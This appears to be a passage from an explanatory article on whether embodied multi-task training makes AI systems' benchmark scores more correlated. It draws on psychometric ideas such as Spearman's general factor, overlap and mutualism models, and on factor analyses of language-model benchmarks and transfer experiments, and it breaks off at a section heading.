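# Does embodied multi-task training make AI capability profiles more correlated?

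## What is a capability profile, and when is it correlated?

A capability profile is the set of scores that one AI system gets across many different tasks. One system may write good code but misread photographs, while another may do the opposite. The profiles of a group of systems are correlated if systems that score higher on one task also tend to score higher on the others. Psychologists have studied this pattern in human test scores since 1904, and most of the statistical tools for studying it in machines come from their work.

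Embodied training is training on data in which a system senses and acts through a real or simulated body. Multi-task training means training one model on many tasks at once instead of a separate model for each. Robotics laboratories now combine the two. If the combination makes skills more correlated than training on text does, evaluators could infer more about a robot-trained system's other skills from a few test scores.

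### The systems

A text-only language model learns by predicting the next word in a very large amount of text. It can describe how to stack cups but cannot see them. A vision-language model takes in both images and text and answers in text. General-purpose models train mainly on text, code and images, and their developers have disclosed no training aimed at robot control.

A robot policy is a model that turns what a robot senses, and usually an instruction, into movements. Researchers long trained a separate policy for each robot, task and environment, on datasets several orders of magnitude smaller than those used for language models, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026). A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a robot policy made by training a vision-language model further on robot data. The term dates from RT-2, a Google model from July 2023. A newer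 family, world-action models, also predicts how the scene in front of the robot will change. Some of these start from a video generator instead of a vision-language model, according to *CogACT2* (2026).

General-purpose models can also control robots, but they need a harness, software that passes camera images to the model and turns its outputs into movements. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) compares 44 policies, including three general-purpose models with no robot training. Kadam and Parsa note that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen control robot arms by planning the task and then writing and running control code.

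### How a vision-language-action model is made

The recipe varies between laboratories, but most versions go through these steps.

1. Developers take a vision-language model that has already learned from web text and images. For π0.7, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, started from Gemma3, a model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network).
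2. People demonstrate tasks, typically by steering a robot remotely. Each recording holds the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints, the commands it received and a written instruction such as "clean up the kitchen".
3. The developers give the model a way to express movement, since a vision-language model produces only text. RT-2 and OpenVLA, an open model of 2024, divide each dimension of movement into small steps and treat each step as if it were a word. The π0 family adds an "action expert", a smaller network that reads the internal state of the larger one and generates smooth motion. In π0.7 it has 860 million parameters.
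4. The model learns to imitate. Given the images, the joint positions and the instruction, it has to predict what the demonstrator did next. It usually predicts an action chunk, a short run of future movements, instead of a single one.
5. Developers often fine-tune the result, which means training it further on a smaller set of data from the robot or task they care about. Some add reinforcement learning, in which the policy improves from the outcomes of its own attempts.

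Step 4 trains the model π to give high probability to the recorded movements. In the notation of Ai and colleagues, it maximises the average of log π(a | o, C) over the recordings, where a is the chunk of actions, o is the recent observations and C is the instruction with any other context. In use, the robot carries out some or all of a chunk, takes new observations and predicts the next chunk.

This procedure can use data from more than one task and more than one embodiment, the particular body a policy controls. The first π0 model learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data, and *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that the model covers seven embodiments and hundreds of tasks.

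### Two meanings of an uneven profile

The scores below are invented. Each is a percentage, and each row is one system's capability profile.

| System | Algebra | Cup stacking | Picture questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 80 |
| B | 70 | 15 | 70 |
| C | 80 | 20 | 70 |
| D | 90 | 25 | 80 |

All four profiles are uneven in the everyday sense, because every system scores at least 50 points lower on cup stacking than on algebra. But the systems rank in the same order on both tasks, with A last and D first, and you can calculate a system's cup-stacking score exactly from its algebra score. By contrast, algebra and picture questions have the same average score, 75, and system B scores 70 on both, but knowing that a system is good at algebra doesn't help you predict how well it does on picture questions.

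A profile can be uneven in two ways. First, one system's scores can differ greatly from task to task, as D's do. This depends heavily on how hard each test is. An easier set of cups would raise the scores in the middle column and make every profile look flatter. Second, a system's rank among its peers can change from task to task. System A, for example, comes last in algebra and joint first with pictures. Only this second kind of unevenness lowers the correlation across systems.

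The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, r. For two tasks x and y, it compares each system's distance from the average on one task with its distance from the average on the other:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The bars mark averages over the systems, and Σ means a sum over them. The result lies between −1 and 1. For algebra and cup stacking the top line comes to 250 and so does the bottom, which gives r = 1. For algebra and picture questions the top line is zero. (Four systems are far too few for a real study, since chance could easily produce either figure.)

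A rank correlation uses the systems' ranks instead of their scores. It is useful when one system is far ahead of the rest. If D's cup-stacking score rose from 25 to 95, the ordinary correlation between cup-stacking and algebra would fall to 0.83, but the rank correlation would stay at 1 because the order of the systems would not change.

Correlation also differs from transfer, which is the effect of training on one task on performance at another. Suppose that practice at stacking cups raised every system's algebra score by five points. That would be positive transfer, but the correlation between the two tasks would not change, because each system's algebra score would stay the same distance from the average. Transfer can raise correlations only if some systems get more of it than others.

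### The general factor in human test scores

A set of more than two tasks forms a "positive manifold" if every pair of tasks correlates positively. The tasks in the invented table do not form one, because picture questions don't correlate with any of the others.

People's scores on different mental tests are consistently positively correlated. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Charles Spearman (1904) compared the results of boys at a preparatory school in classics, French, English and mathematics with their musical ability and their skill at telling two tones apart. All fifteen correlations were positive, ranging from 0.40 between music and pitch to 0.83 between classics and French. The subjects that correlated most strongly with one measure also tended to correlate most strongly with the rest. Spearman concluded that all these abilities draw, in different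 degrees, on one "common fundamental Function", which later psychologists call the general factor, or g.

Spearman noted that the best musician in the school was far from the top intellectually. This did not contradict the correlation he had found, because a correlation is a tendency and allows exceptions. He also showed that imprecise measurement hides real relationships. He had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target, and their hits correlated at only 0.52, since neither was a perfect shot. One shooter's repeated rounds correlated at 0.74 and the other's at 0.36. Spearman divided 0.52 by √(0.74 × 0.36) to correct for this inconsistency and got 1.00. The same problem arises with any noisy test, including a robot trial repeated only a few times.

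Spearman's samples were small, and his main correlation for pitch came from only 22 boys, but later studies have found the same pattern. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, cite John Carroll's re-analysis of more than 400 twentieth-century studies, which found positive correlations throughout, even in data from researchers who had denied that a general factor exists. The pattern also appears outside rich Western countries. In *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, 217 Ecuadorian adults took eleven tests, and all 55 pairs correlated positively. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, report that human test scores typically have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50, and that a general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance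 in people's scores.

The second figure comes from factor analysis, a family of methods that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated scores. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. The factor's share of the variance is the average of the squared loadings. For example, *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports loadings of 0.550, 0.626, 0.532 and −0.794 for four tests, using data from about 27,000 people. The last loading is negative because a high score on that test means a slow time. The squared loadings average 0.40, so the general factor accounts for 40% of the variance.

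In principal component analysis, a related method, the first component accounted for 55% of the total variance in the same four tests. This component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most total variance, including measurement error and variance specific to one test, whereas a common factor captures only the variance the tests share. Studies of AI systems report one figure or the other, and the component's share is normally larger.

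A second weakness of the first component's share is that it depends on the number of tasks as well as on their correlations. If n tasks all correlate with one another at r, the first component takes (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of the variance. Three tasks that correlate at 0.5 therefore give 67%, while twelve give 54%. Three tasks with no correlation at all still give 33%. The invented table also gives 67%, although a third of its tasks are uncorrelated with the others. A large first share is necessary for a general factor but does not establish one, a point that *g versus c*, a comparison of individual and group intelligence, makes about human data. It is safer to look at the correlations themselves, and to compare shares only between sets of tasks of similar size and kind.

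The cause of the human pattern is still unknown. Deary and colleagues reject the old charge that the general factor is just a by-product of the statistics, but they also note that Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary critic of Spearman, showed how positive correlations could arise without any single underlying ability. Correlated scores in machines may not reflect a single ability either, because differences in size or amount of training can also make scores rise together.

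### Why "embodied against text-only" is not a clean contrast

The ideal test would compare two groups of systems similar in size, starting point and amount of training. One group would get embodied multi-task training, and the other would train on text instead. Both groups would then attempt the same varied set of tasks. If embodied multi-task training makes capability profiles more correlated, the average correlation between pairs of tasks should be higher in the embodied group.

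Real systems do not divide up this way. Some generalist robot policies learn from scratch, but Ai and colleagues observe that developers more commonly begin with a pretrained vision-language or video model. A typical VLA has therefore trained on a large amount of web data before it learns to control a robot, and many continue to train on web data afterwards. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) mixes robot demonstrations with questions about images so that the model keeps its language and vision abilities while it learns to act. Its training objective gives the vision-language part a tenth of the weight of the robot part. At the other extreme, Kadam and Parsa list several small VLAs that skip large-scale robot training and learn only from demonstrations of the tasks at hand.

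This makes a high correlation among VLAs hard to interpret. It might come from their robot data or from the web-trained models they are built on. General-purpose models aren't a clean baseline either, because the leading ones are also trained on images and their developers seldom disclose all of the training data.

It is also hard to find tasks that both groups can attempt. A text-only model cannot stack cups without help, and a policy that outputs only joint commands cannot take an algebra exam. In practice, the evidence comes from narrower comparisons: robot policies against one another on physical tasks, language models against one another on written tasks, and single models before and after they learn to control a robot. The last kind is mainly evidence about transfer, because a correlation has to be calculated across several models, and testing one model on many tasks gives only its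 profile.

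## How can training make different abilities rise and fall together?

Any of these comparisons can show a positive correlation even if no skill has helped another. Psychologists face the same problem with human test scores, where they have explained the general factor by a single common cause, by overlapping components, or by abilities that help each other grow. Each explanation has a counterpart in AI training.

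### One common cause

Spearman explained g, the function common to all tests, as a "mental energy" that some people have more of than others. Later psychologists proposed measurable causes, such as the speed of information processing, working memory or brain size. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) notes that none of these is generally accepted as the single cause of g.

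Scale is the obvious possible reason for AI systems' abilities to rise and fall together. It includes the computation used in training, the number of parameters, and the amount and quality of the data. A developer with ten times a rival's budget will usually produce a model that is better at both algebra and questions about pictures, even if neither skill helps the other.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, measured part of this effect using language models' scores on 19 reasoning and language tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each score from the model's parameter count and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and some pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. But models of the same size can differ greatly in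 the amount and quality of their training data, so much of the remaining correlation may still be due to scale.

### Overlapping components

From 1916, Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson argued that the mind contains a large number of small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test calls on a random sample of them. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap. Suppose there are N bonds and two tests use fractions p₁ and p₂ of them. On average they share p₁p₂N bonds, and Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, gives the expected correlation as

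r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N · p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

Two tests that each use half of the bonds therefore correlate at 0.5, and two that each use a tenth correlate at 0.1.

Tredoux doubts that this is a real alternative to Spearman's theory, because any bond can contribute to any test, which makes each bond a small piece of general ability. Van der Maas and colleagues also list several empirical objections from earlier critics. One is that brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, which is odd if every test draws on the same pool of bonds.

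Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory replaces the unspecified bonds with psychological processes. According to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, tests draw on general processes of attention, such as keeping a goal in mind, and on specific verbal or spatial processes. The general processes are used in more tests than the specific ones, but no single process is used in all of them. In this theory, the general factor results from the correlations rather than causing them. The theory also treats each domain as a separate requirement. A strong spatial process can make up for a weak spatial process but not for a lapse of attention, so the chance of solving a problem is the product of the chances of meeting each requirement.

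Robot tasks often depend on some of the same skills. To stack cups, a policy has to recognise them, understand the instruction and close the gripper at the right moment. If it grips properly in only 30% of attempts, it can't succeed more often than that, however good its vision is. If policies differ mainly in how well they grip, their scores on all gripping tasks will correlate, but their algebra scores need not rise and fall with them. So if shared skills are the main reason abilities move together, embodied training should make scores on physical tasks correlate more with each other than with scores on written tasks.

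Language models may also have overlap in their training data. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) looks for this overlap using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a piece of text. A model's perplexities across a large collection of text roughly indicate what it has learned from, and different benchmarks correspond to different subsets of those perplexities.

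### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues propose that abilities start out uncorrelated and become correlated because each helps others to develop. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child to find better strategies, and better strategies make more efficient use of memory. They call this mutualism and describe it with an equation that biologists use for species that benefit one another:

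rate of change of xᵢ = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Without help, an ability grows along an S-shaped curve and levels off at Kᵢ, but it levels off higher when other abilities help it.

The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. When the limits were uncorrelated and the abilities did not help each other, the abilities did not correlate. When the limits correlated at 0.5, as they would with a common cause, the abilities also correlated at about 0.5. In a third simulation, the limits were again uncorrelated, but the abilities helped each other, with every M set to 0.05. The abilities again correlated at close to 0.5, and a single general factor fitted the scores well, although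 the simulation contained no such factor.

Such weak help has a large effect only because there are so many abilities. With two abilities, growth stops when x₁ = K₁ + Mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + Mx₁. If the two limits vary equally, the correlation between the abilities is 2M/(1 + M²), which is only 0.10 when M is 0.05. With sixteen abilities, the same calculation gives 0.51, because each ability also gets indirect help through the others. Transfer between tasks is the counterpart of M in AI training. If mutualism applies there, the number of tasks in the training mixture could matter as much as how strongly any two of them help each other.

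The researchers also let M vary so widely that about a fifth of its values were negative, meaning that those influences were harmful, and the abilities still formed a positive manifold.

Correlations alone can't show which account is right. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a short research note, notes that Thomson's bonds can reproduce the correlations of a factor model as closely as you like. *Measuring mental capacity* also finds Thomson's model statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's. Van der Maas and colleagues say mutualism is likewise indistinguishable from a single-factor model in the simplest case, where all abilities help each other equally. To tell the accounts apart, researchers have to change one ability and see what happens to the others. That is difficult with people but much easier with AI models, which researchers can copy and retrain.

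### A worked example

A pair of equations shows how scale and transfer combine. Suppose that each system's scores on two tasks are

x₁ = s + d₁ + t·d₂

x₂ = s + d₂ + t·d₁

All the quantities are measured as distances from the average across systems. A system's scale, s, has variance v. Its developers also put task-specific effort, such as extra practice data, into each of the two tasks. These efforts, d₁ and d₂, are independent of each other and of scale, and each has variance 1. Transfer, t, is the share of the effort on one task that also benefits the other. If t is negative, training for one task harms the other, which researchers call interference.

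The correlation is the covariance of the two scores (the average product of their distances from the mean) divided by their variance, which is the same for both. Scale enters both scores in full and adds v to the covariance. The effort d₁ enters x₁ with weight 1 and x₂ with weight t, so it adds t, and d₂ adds another t. All other products average to zero because their parts are independent. Each score has variance v + 1 + t². Therefore

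r = (v + 2t) / (v + 1 + t²)

| Variance of scale, v | Transfer, t | Correlation, r | Source of the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.80 | Transfer alone |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | Scale alone |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.64 | Scale, in spite of interference |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.23 | Scale, among systems of similar scale |

The top two rows have nearly the same correlation, but only one involves transfer, so a high correlation doesn't prove that skills help each other. The research group Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 AI benchmarks, which either row would explain about equally well.

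Differences in scale can also hide interference, where training for one task damages performance on the other. With t at −0.2, the correlation would be −0.38 if there were no differences in scale, but 0.64 if the differences were large. Someone who saw only the 0.64 would have no reason to suspect interference.

One way to look for hidden interference is to remove the general factor and correlate what remains. Krakauer (2026) did this in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* for 19 language models on five benchmarks. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24, which Krakauer takes as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. But removing the factor itself creates negative correlations. If five tests shared only an equal dependence on one factor, removing the first component would leave correlations of −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, so the observed average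 is almost exactly what you would expect without any interference. Individual pairs are more suggestive of interference. School arithmetic and graduate-level science questions, for example, had a remaining correlation of −0.80, though 19 models is a small sample.

Correlations also depend on how widely effort varies. If the variance of d₁ and d₂ fell from 1 to 0.25, with v at 3 and no transfer, r would rise from 0.75 to 0.92. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, found a similar effect in real models. They fine-tuned a copy of each of 61 language models for each of 24 benchmarks, so that all the models had the same preparation before each test.

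They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on how often two tests put a pair of models in the same order. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 88% of model pairs, up from 76%. The first principal component then accounted for 86% of the variance. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar result for two mathematics benchmarks, using a method that needs no separate training data.

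The same thing could happen in robotics. If laboratories all train on the same public datasets in the same proportions, their policies will differ less in how much effort went into each task. Their capability profiles could then be highly correlated even if learning one task didn't help with any other.

### Systems of similar scale

The correlation falls from 0.75 in the second row of the table to 0.23 in the fourth. The training is the same in both rows, but the systems in the fourth row are closer together in scale, so differences in effort account for more of the differences in their scores.

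Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, analysed results from over 40 benchmarks up to January 2024. Benchmarks agreed less about groups of models that were neighbours in the rankings than about groups drawn at random, and the gap widened as the groups got smaller. Part of the reason is measurement noise, since chance can easily reverse the order of two models with nearly equal scores. Correlations were also unstable in small groups, with a standard deviation approaching 0.25 across random groups of only a few models. Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models from across the whole range of quality.

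A narrow range of model sizes could badly distort a comparison between robot policies and language models. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested run from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. If the robot policies all had close to four billion parameters, the language models' abilities would probably look more correlated even if both kinds of training worked in the same way.

A narrow range does make transfer easier to detect, though. Raising t from 0 to 0.5 increases the correlation from 0.75 to 0.94 when v is 3, and from 0.23 to 0.84 when v is 0.3.

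### What different kinds of evidence can show

In a transfer experiment, researchers train two copies of one model in the same way, except that one copy also trains on task 1, and then compare the two on task 2. This is the best way to estimate t, because everything else, including scale, stays fixed. It doesn't give the correlation, which also depends on how much real systems differ in scale and effort.

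An evaluator needs correlations across models to infer one score from another. These correlations don't establish why the scores vary together, and they may not hold for systems unlike those in the sample.

Joint gains over time are the weakest evidence about causes. A child's height and vocabulary both increase with age, but neither causes the other. AI developers likewise improve many things with each release. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. Subtracting that trend lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, so time explains some of the general factor but not most of it. Joint gains can still help with forecasting, as long as developers keep improving the same things together.

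### An experiment that would answer the question

Researchers could match an embodied group with a comparison group by building the models in pairs, with both models in a pair starting from the same vision-language model. One would train on robot demonstrations, and the other on text and images about the same activities, with no recorded movements. Both would train with the same amount of computation, and the pairs would span a range of sizes so that scale varied equally in both groups.

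Researchers would also have to deliberately vary how much training each ability gets. If all the models in a group trained on the same mixture, their scores would differ mostly by chance. The training data could be divided into families, such as handling objects, finding a route and counting, each with a robot version and a text-and-image version. For each pair of models, the researchers would choose the amount of data from each family at random and give both models the same amounts.

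These draws should be independent. If the total were fixed, more data on one family would mean less on another. With two families and no differences in scale, d₂ would equal −d₁ and the correlation would be −1 for any t below 1, so it would not reflect transfer.

Every model would get the same harness or the same brief fine-tuning in robot control, so that both groups could take the physical tests as well as the written and visual ones. The researchers could compare the groups' average correlations and, because they chose the amounts of data, also estimate t for each pair of families. If the embodied group had higher correlations and larger values of t, transfer would be the likely cause. Higher correlations without more transfer would suggest that a shared component, such as gripping, limits many tasks. Two further groups, in which each model trained on only one family, would help separate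 the effect of having a body from the effect of practising many tasks.

The experiment would need many models. For a single pair of tasks, each group would need about 160 models to give an 80% chance of telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 at the usual 5% significance level. Averaging over many pairs of tasks would reduce that number. Training on this scale has a precedent, since Zhang and colleagues produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, but they ran all their tests on computers. Testing hundreds of models on real robots would take far longer, so the physical tasks would probably have to run mostly in simulation.

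## How correlated are abilities learned mainly from text?

Even without that experiment, researchers know a lot about how correlated abilities are in models trained mainly on text, because they have tested hundreds of language models on the same written tests. Embodied training would have to produce higher correlations than those found in these models' scores.

### Agreement between benchmarks

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, which it sorted by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and everything else. The median correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch's methods note swaps these two figures, apparently by mistake.) A model's rank on one coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on a second coding test.

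Some of these correlations are based on very few models, since a pair of benchmarks needed only five models in common to be included. Epoch AI also warns that the figures depend on how far apart the models' release dates are. METR's Time Horizons, which estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, has scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any benchmark would rank those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, which tests understanding of long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other tests. The effect of release dates can be large. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), an overall capability score has a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date across 757 models.

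### How many factors?

Three factor analyses from 2026 used very different samples. Krakauer's was the smallest, with 19 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used one independent tester's results for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) ran 65 models on all 163 tasks in WILD, a new dataset of more than 109,000 questions. That study left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

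The last column of the table converts each share of variance into an average correlation, because a first component's share depends on the number of tests. If all the tests correlate equally, the average correlation for a first component with share S in n tests is (nS − 1)/(n − 1). For a common factor, the share itself is a fair estimate of the average correlation.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance | Implied average correlation |
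|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% (first component) | 0.87 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% (common factor) | 0.75 |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 | almost 70% (first component) | 0.70 |

After the conversion, the two larger studies are close to Epoch's 0.73. Krakauer's figure is the highest and the least reliable. In a slightly larger set of benchmarks, Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems, and MMLU-Pro, a collection of hard exam questions from many academic subjects. This figure also comes from a small sample, because only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks. The earliest models have no MMLU-Pro scores because they were released before it existed.

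Earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors. According to *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, using 29 models and 27 tasks. A year later, Ilić and Gignac found a general factor in 591 models' scores on twelve tests, with an average correlation of 0.73. Another group has since found eight factors in 60 models. Zhu notes that the count depends as much on the rule for deciding when to stop adding factors as on the data. One strict rule, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than a factor normally would in random data of the same shape. This rule keeps one factor each in Krakauer's data and Haznitrama and colleagues' data, and up to three in WILD.

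Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the possible structures directly in *AI Cartography*. Using the answers of more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard, they fitted six structures to the correlations between questions from six benchmarks and measured how well each structure predicted answers they had held back.

| Structure | Misfit | Predictive accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
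| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Six correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor that acts through six narrower ones | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| A general factor alongside six independent ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The same, but the six may correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Misfit is a standard index of the gap between the correlations a structure implies and those in the data, so lower is better. Predictive accuracy is the chance that a structure assigns a higher probability to a correct answer than to an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

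Six unrelated factors predict answers well, presumably because a model's other answers on the same benchmark help predict each one. But this structure fits worst because it leaves out the correlations between benchmarks. A single factor fits better but predicts slightly worse. Hardy and colleagues prefer the fifth structure, a bifactor model, in which each answer depends on a general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark. The last structure fits slightly better than the bifactor model but predicts much worse, which suggests that it overfits.

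In the bifactor model, the general factor rises steadily with the number of parameters. The narrower factors depend more on how developers tuned a model. Models with a chat template, a sign of tuning to follow instructions, score much higher on the factor for instruction following and lower on the factor for MuSR, a benchmark of long reasoning puzzles told as stories. Hardy and colleagues suggest that tuning for one ability may damage the other. The loss is less certain than the gain because the size of the loss varied far more between samples of questions. The choice of which models to tune also wasn't random, so the tuned models may differ from the rest in other ways.

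### Claudiness

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a similar hint of specialisation. In a principal component analysis of benchmarks created since 2023, the first component accounted for about half of the variance, and the second was only just larger than expected from random data. This second component gave positive weights to tests in which a model acts as an agent, for example by doing office work in a simulated company, operating a desktop computer or building a factory in a video game. It gave negative weights to video understanding, a visual physics test and extremely hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

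According to the post, Claudiness arose because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and this work did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. If so, Claudiness is an example of task-specific effort with limited transfer.

Epoch AI uses the result to compare two worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both. Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world and sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data.

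The contingent world adds a possibility that the equations for scale and transfer left out, since they treated the efforts on two tasks as independent. Suppose that developers who put more effort into one task also tend to put more into the other, and that the two efforts correlate at ρ. Without any transfer, the correlation between the scores is then

r = (v + ρ) / (v + 1)

where v is again the variance of scale. If all the models had the same scale, r would simply equal ρ. Skills that never help each other would correlate at 0.7 if developers' efforts did.

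### Models of similar size or date

Differences in model size and release date account for some, but not most, of the correlation between written tests. The average correlation in Kearns's data was still 0.48 after adjusting for parameter count, although Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such data mostly reflects model size.

Developers of the leading models seldom publish parameter counts, so researchers usually adjust for release date instead. When Krakauer subtracted the date trend from the five benchmarks, the average correlation fell from about 0.87 to 0.71. Among 96 configurations of leading models on a July 2026 leaderboard, the average rank correlation was 0.79. When Zhu made a similar adjustment to these data, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. These adjustments may remove too much, because later models have better data and methods,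 so part of the date trend is real improvement in ability.

A more direct check compares only models released at about the same time. For seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, Krakauer's first component accounted for 92% of the variance on the five benchmarks, compared with 77% for seven models from the following six months. By the same conversion as before, the average correlation fell from about 0.9 to about 0.7. Krakauer attributes this to laboratories starting to specialise after a period in which they all relied on larger models and more data. Some fine-tuned their models for code, for example, while others changed the architecture so that only part of the network processes each input.

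Seven models are too few to establish such a fall. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models at random, the first component still exceeded 58% about one time in twenty. The later models also scored higher, averaging 80% instead of 59%. Scores bunch together near a benchmark's ceiling, which lowers correlations even if no model specialises. A third group, from September 2024 onwards, includes the first reasoning models and has a first component of only 64% on four benchmarks, but it contains just four models.

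On written tests, the average correlation is about 0.7 to 0.8 among models of all kinds, and roughly 0.5 to 0.7 after adjusting for model size or date. Even the lower end matches the average for human test scores, which is 0.45 to 0.50. The adjusted range is the fairer baseline for a group of robot policies that are all recent and similar in size.

### Pictures and space

Nearly all of the tests behind these figures consist of text. Zhu left the only benchmark with images out of the main analysis because too few models had scores on it. The results are therefore a weaker guide to physical skills, which depend on vision and a sense of space.

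Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models that accept images three tests that psychologists use with people. In Raven's matrices, the model works out the missing piece of a three-by-three pattern. In a test of spatial working memory, it opens boxes to find hidden tokens and loses points for searching the same box needlessly. In a card-sorting test, it has to discover the sorting rule, which changes without warning. Each test had text versions and picture versions.

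The models' overall scores on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on eleven standard benchmarks. Their scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated with that average at only 0.09. With at most ten models, the true value of the second correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so it is weak evidence that the picture version measures a separate ability.

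The gap in performance is clearer. The models did worse with pictures than with text on all three tests, whereas people found the picture matrices much easier than the text ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.63 on spatial working memory with the picture alone and 0.99 with a text description added, although the description contained no new information. All ten models date from 2025, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap. The gap doesn't lower any correlation by itself, but it means that a high score on written tests may be weak evidence of how well a model can use visual information.

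### Does training in mathematics help with anything else?

Transfer experiments on text-trained models give a baseline for the other half of the question. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not improved as much in other areas. Because the models differed in many ways, the researchers also trained copies of a single model, Qwen3-14B-Base, only on mathematics, using about 47,000 problems.

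Two copies learned by imitating a larger model's solutions word by word, after the researchers discarded those with wrong final answers. One imitated solutions with extended reasoning, and the other imitated solutions without it. A third copy learned by reinforcement learning, receiving a reward whenever its own solution reached the right answer.

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
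|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation, extended reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Imitation, no extended reasoning | 32.3 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Each figure is the average percentage score on four benchmarks. The non-reasoning benchmarks cover answering questions about a passage, applying common sense about time, following instructions and detecting false statements.

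Training the model to imitate long solutions greatly improved its mathematics scores but cut its average on non-reasoning tasks by more than half. Reinforcement learning improved scores in mathematics, other reasoning and non-reasoning tasks. Nearly all of imitation's apparent gain in other reasoning comes from a planning benchmark on which the original model scored only 10.7%. On the other three reasoning benchmarks, which cover science, programming and medicine, the average barely changed after imitation, from 36.6 to 37.5 with extended reasoning, while reinforcement learning raised it to 46.2.

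Some of the gains from reinforcement learning may have little to do with mathematical skill. Training started with a raw model that its developers had not yet tuned to answer users. The model scored only 10% on questions about a passage, so it may often have failed to answer in the expected form. Practice at giving answers that a program can check could fix that problem in any subject.

The table also shows how transfer can affect correlations among models of the same size. Across its four rows, which are all versions of one model, mathematics correlates with other reasoning at 0.83 but with non-reasoning at only 0.04. These results can't be generalized to other models. But if some developers use a method that damages unrelated skills and others use one that doesn't, mathematics scores will predict those skills less well.

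### Why imitation did more damage

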